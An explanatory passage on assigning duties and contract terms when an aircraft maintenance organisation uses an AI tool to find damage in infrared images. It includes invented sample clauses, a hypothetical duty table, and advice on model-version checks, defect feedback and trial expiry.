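A simple way to tell whether a tool replaces part of an inspection is to ask what work staff would have to redo if its result were lost. Inspectors who had already examined all the images would lose only a second opinion. If they would have to go back and examine 500 images, the tool was replacing part of the inspection, even if the contract describes it differently.

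Bonomo and colleagues give negotiators five questions for testing a contract clause: what triggers the right, when the employer must act, what it must provide or avoid, who judges compliance and what remedy applies. An invented clause such as "The tool is advisory only and the technician remains responsible" answers none of them. It gives the technician no extra time, no raw images and no right to hold the aircraft, and makes the technician easier to blame afterwards.

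A more useful clause, also invented, might read:

> The inspector shall examine every original image and record a result before closing a critical-structure inspection. A clean result from the tool does not count as an inspection. The production manager shall provide the time stated on the work card. If that time is not available, the task stays open. The quality manager shall check compliance each month and may suspend use of the tool.

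An employer that cannot meet these terms should not call the tool advisory for that inspection.

### Sample duty table for an image-inspection tool

The following table is a hypothetical example, not a legal template or any company's procedure. In the example, a maintenance organisation buys a tool to find damage in infrared images of composite panels, and inspectors still examine every image of critical structures.

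| Duty | Owner | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Select the tool and define its permitted use | Engineering manager | Purchase approval and manual |
| Disclose known weaknesses and test results | Supplier | Contract and technical file |
| Test the tool with the hangar's own inspectors | Senior non-destructive testing specialist | Trial report |
| Accept the remaining risk | Senior manager responsible for inspection | Safety-risk assessment |
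| Provide time, training and raw images | Production manager | Roster, training record and work card |
| Examine the images and record a result before seeing the marks | Authorised inspector | Decision log |
| Dismiss a mark on a critical structure | Authorised inspector, after a different test | Work card, with the test result |
| Sign the release to service | Certifying staff | Release certificate |
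| Report damage outside the ordered task | Authorised inspector | Defect report to certifying staff and the CAMO |
| Check the model version and settings | Named tool custodian on each shift | Start-of-shift log |
| Send defects found later back to the hangar | CAMO reliability engineer | Defect report with earlier inspection dates |
| Compare those defects with the old images | Senior non-destructive testing specialist | Quarterly performance review |
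| Suspend the tool | Any inspector for the current shift; quality manager for longer | Suspension notice and manual |
| Preserve images and logs after the contract ends | Records manager | Retention plan and supplier contract |

Organisations will probably have little difficulty deciding who signs for the work, because the law requires it. They can more easily overlook a change to the AI model. The supplier knows it released an update and the IT department knows it installed one, but the inspector may see the same screen as before. All three can do their jobs properly without asking whether the hangar's trial results still apply to the updated model.

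The software could prevent this by blocking unapproved versions. As a second safeguard, the tool custodian could run the same 100 test images through the model at the start of each shift and after every update. An unchanged model should give the same results on the same image files, so any difference is a reason to stop and find out what changed. Identical results would not prove that the model is unchanged, since an update might affect only its results for kinds of damage missing from the test set.

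Other changes can matter even when the version number stays the same. Bonomo and colleagues would require an employer to notify the union again when it changes a system's data, threshold, purpose, users or location. A maintenance organisation could require a new safety review after any of the same changes. A new infrared camera should also prompt a review, because the model may perform worse on its images.

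Reports of defects found later can also fail to reach the people who need them. Suppose one hangar clears a panel with the tool in March, and a different hangar finds a large separation in the same panel two years later. The second hangar repairs it and has no reason to contact the first. Only the CAMO receives records from both, so unless someone there is responsible for comparing them, the first hangar will keep using the tool without learning that it may have missed the separation.

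Someone also needs to be responsible for trials. A maintenance organisation might try an inspection tool for three months alongside normal inspections, find it convenient and keep using it after those inspections stop. Bonomo and colleagues propose that trials expire automatically rather than expand silently into normal use. The engineering manager could give the trial software an end date and require signed approval to extend the trial.
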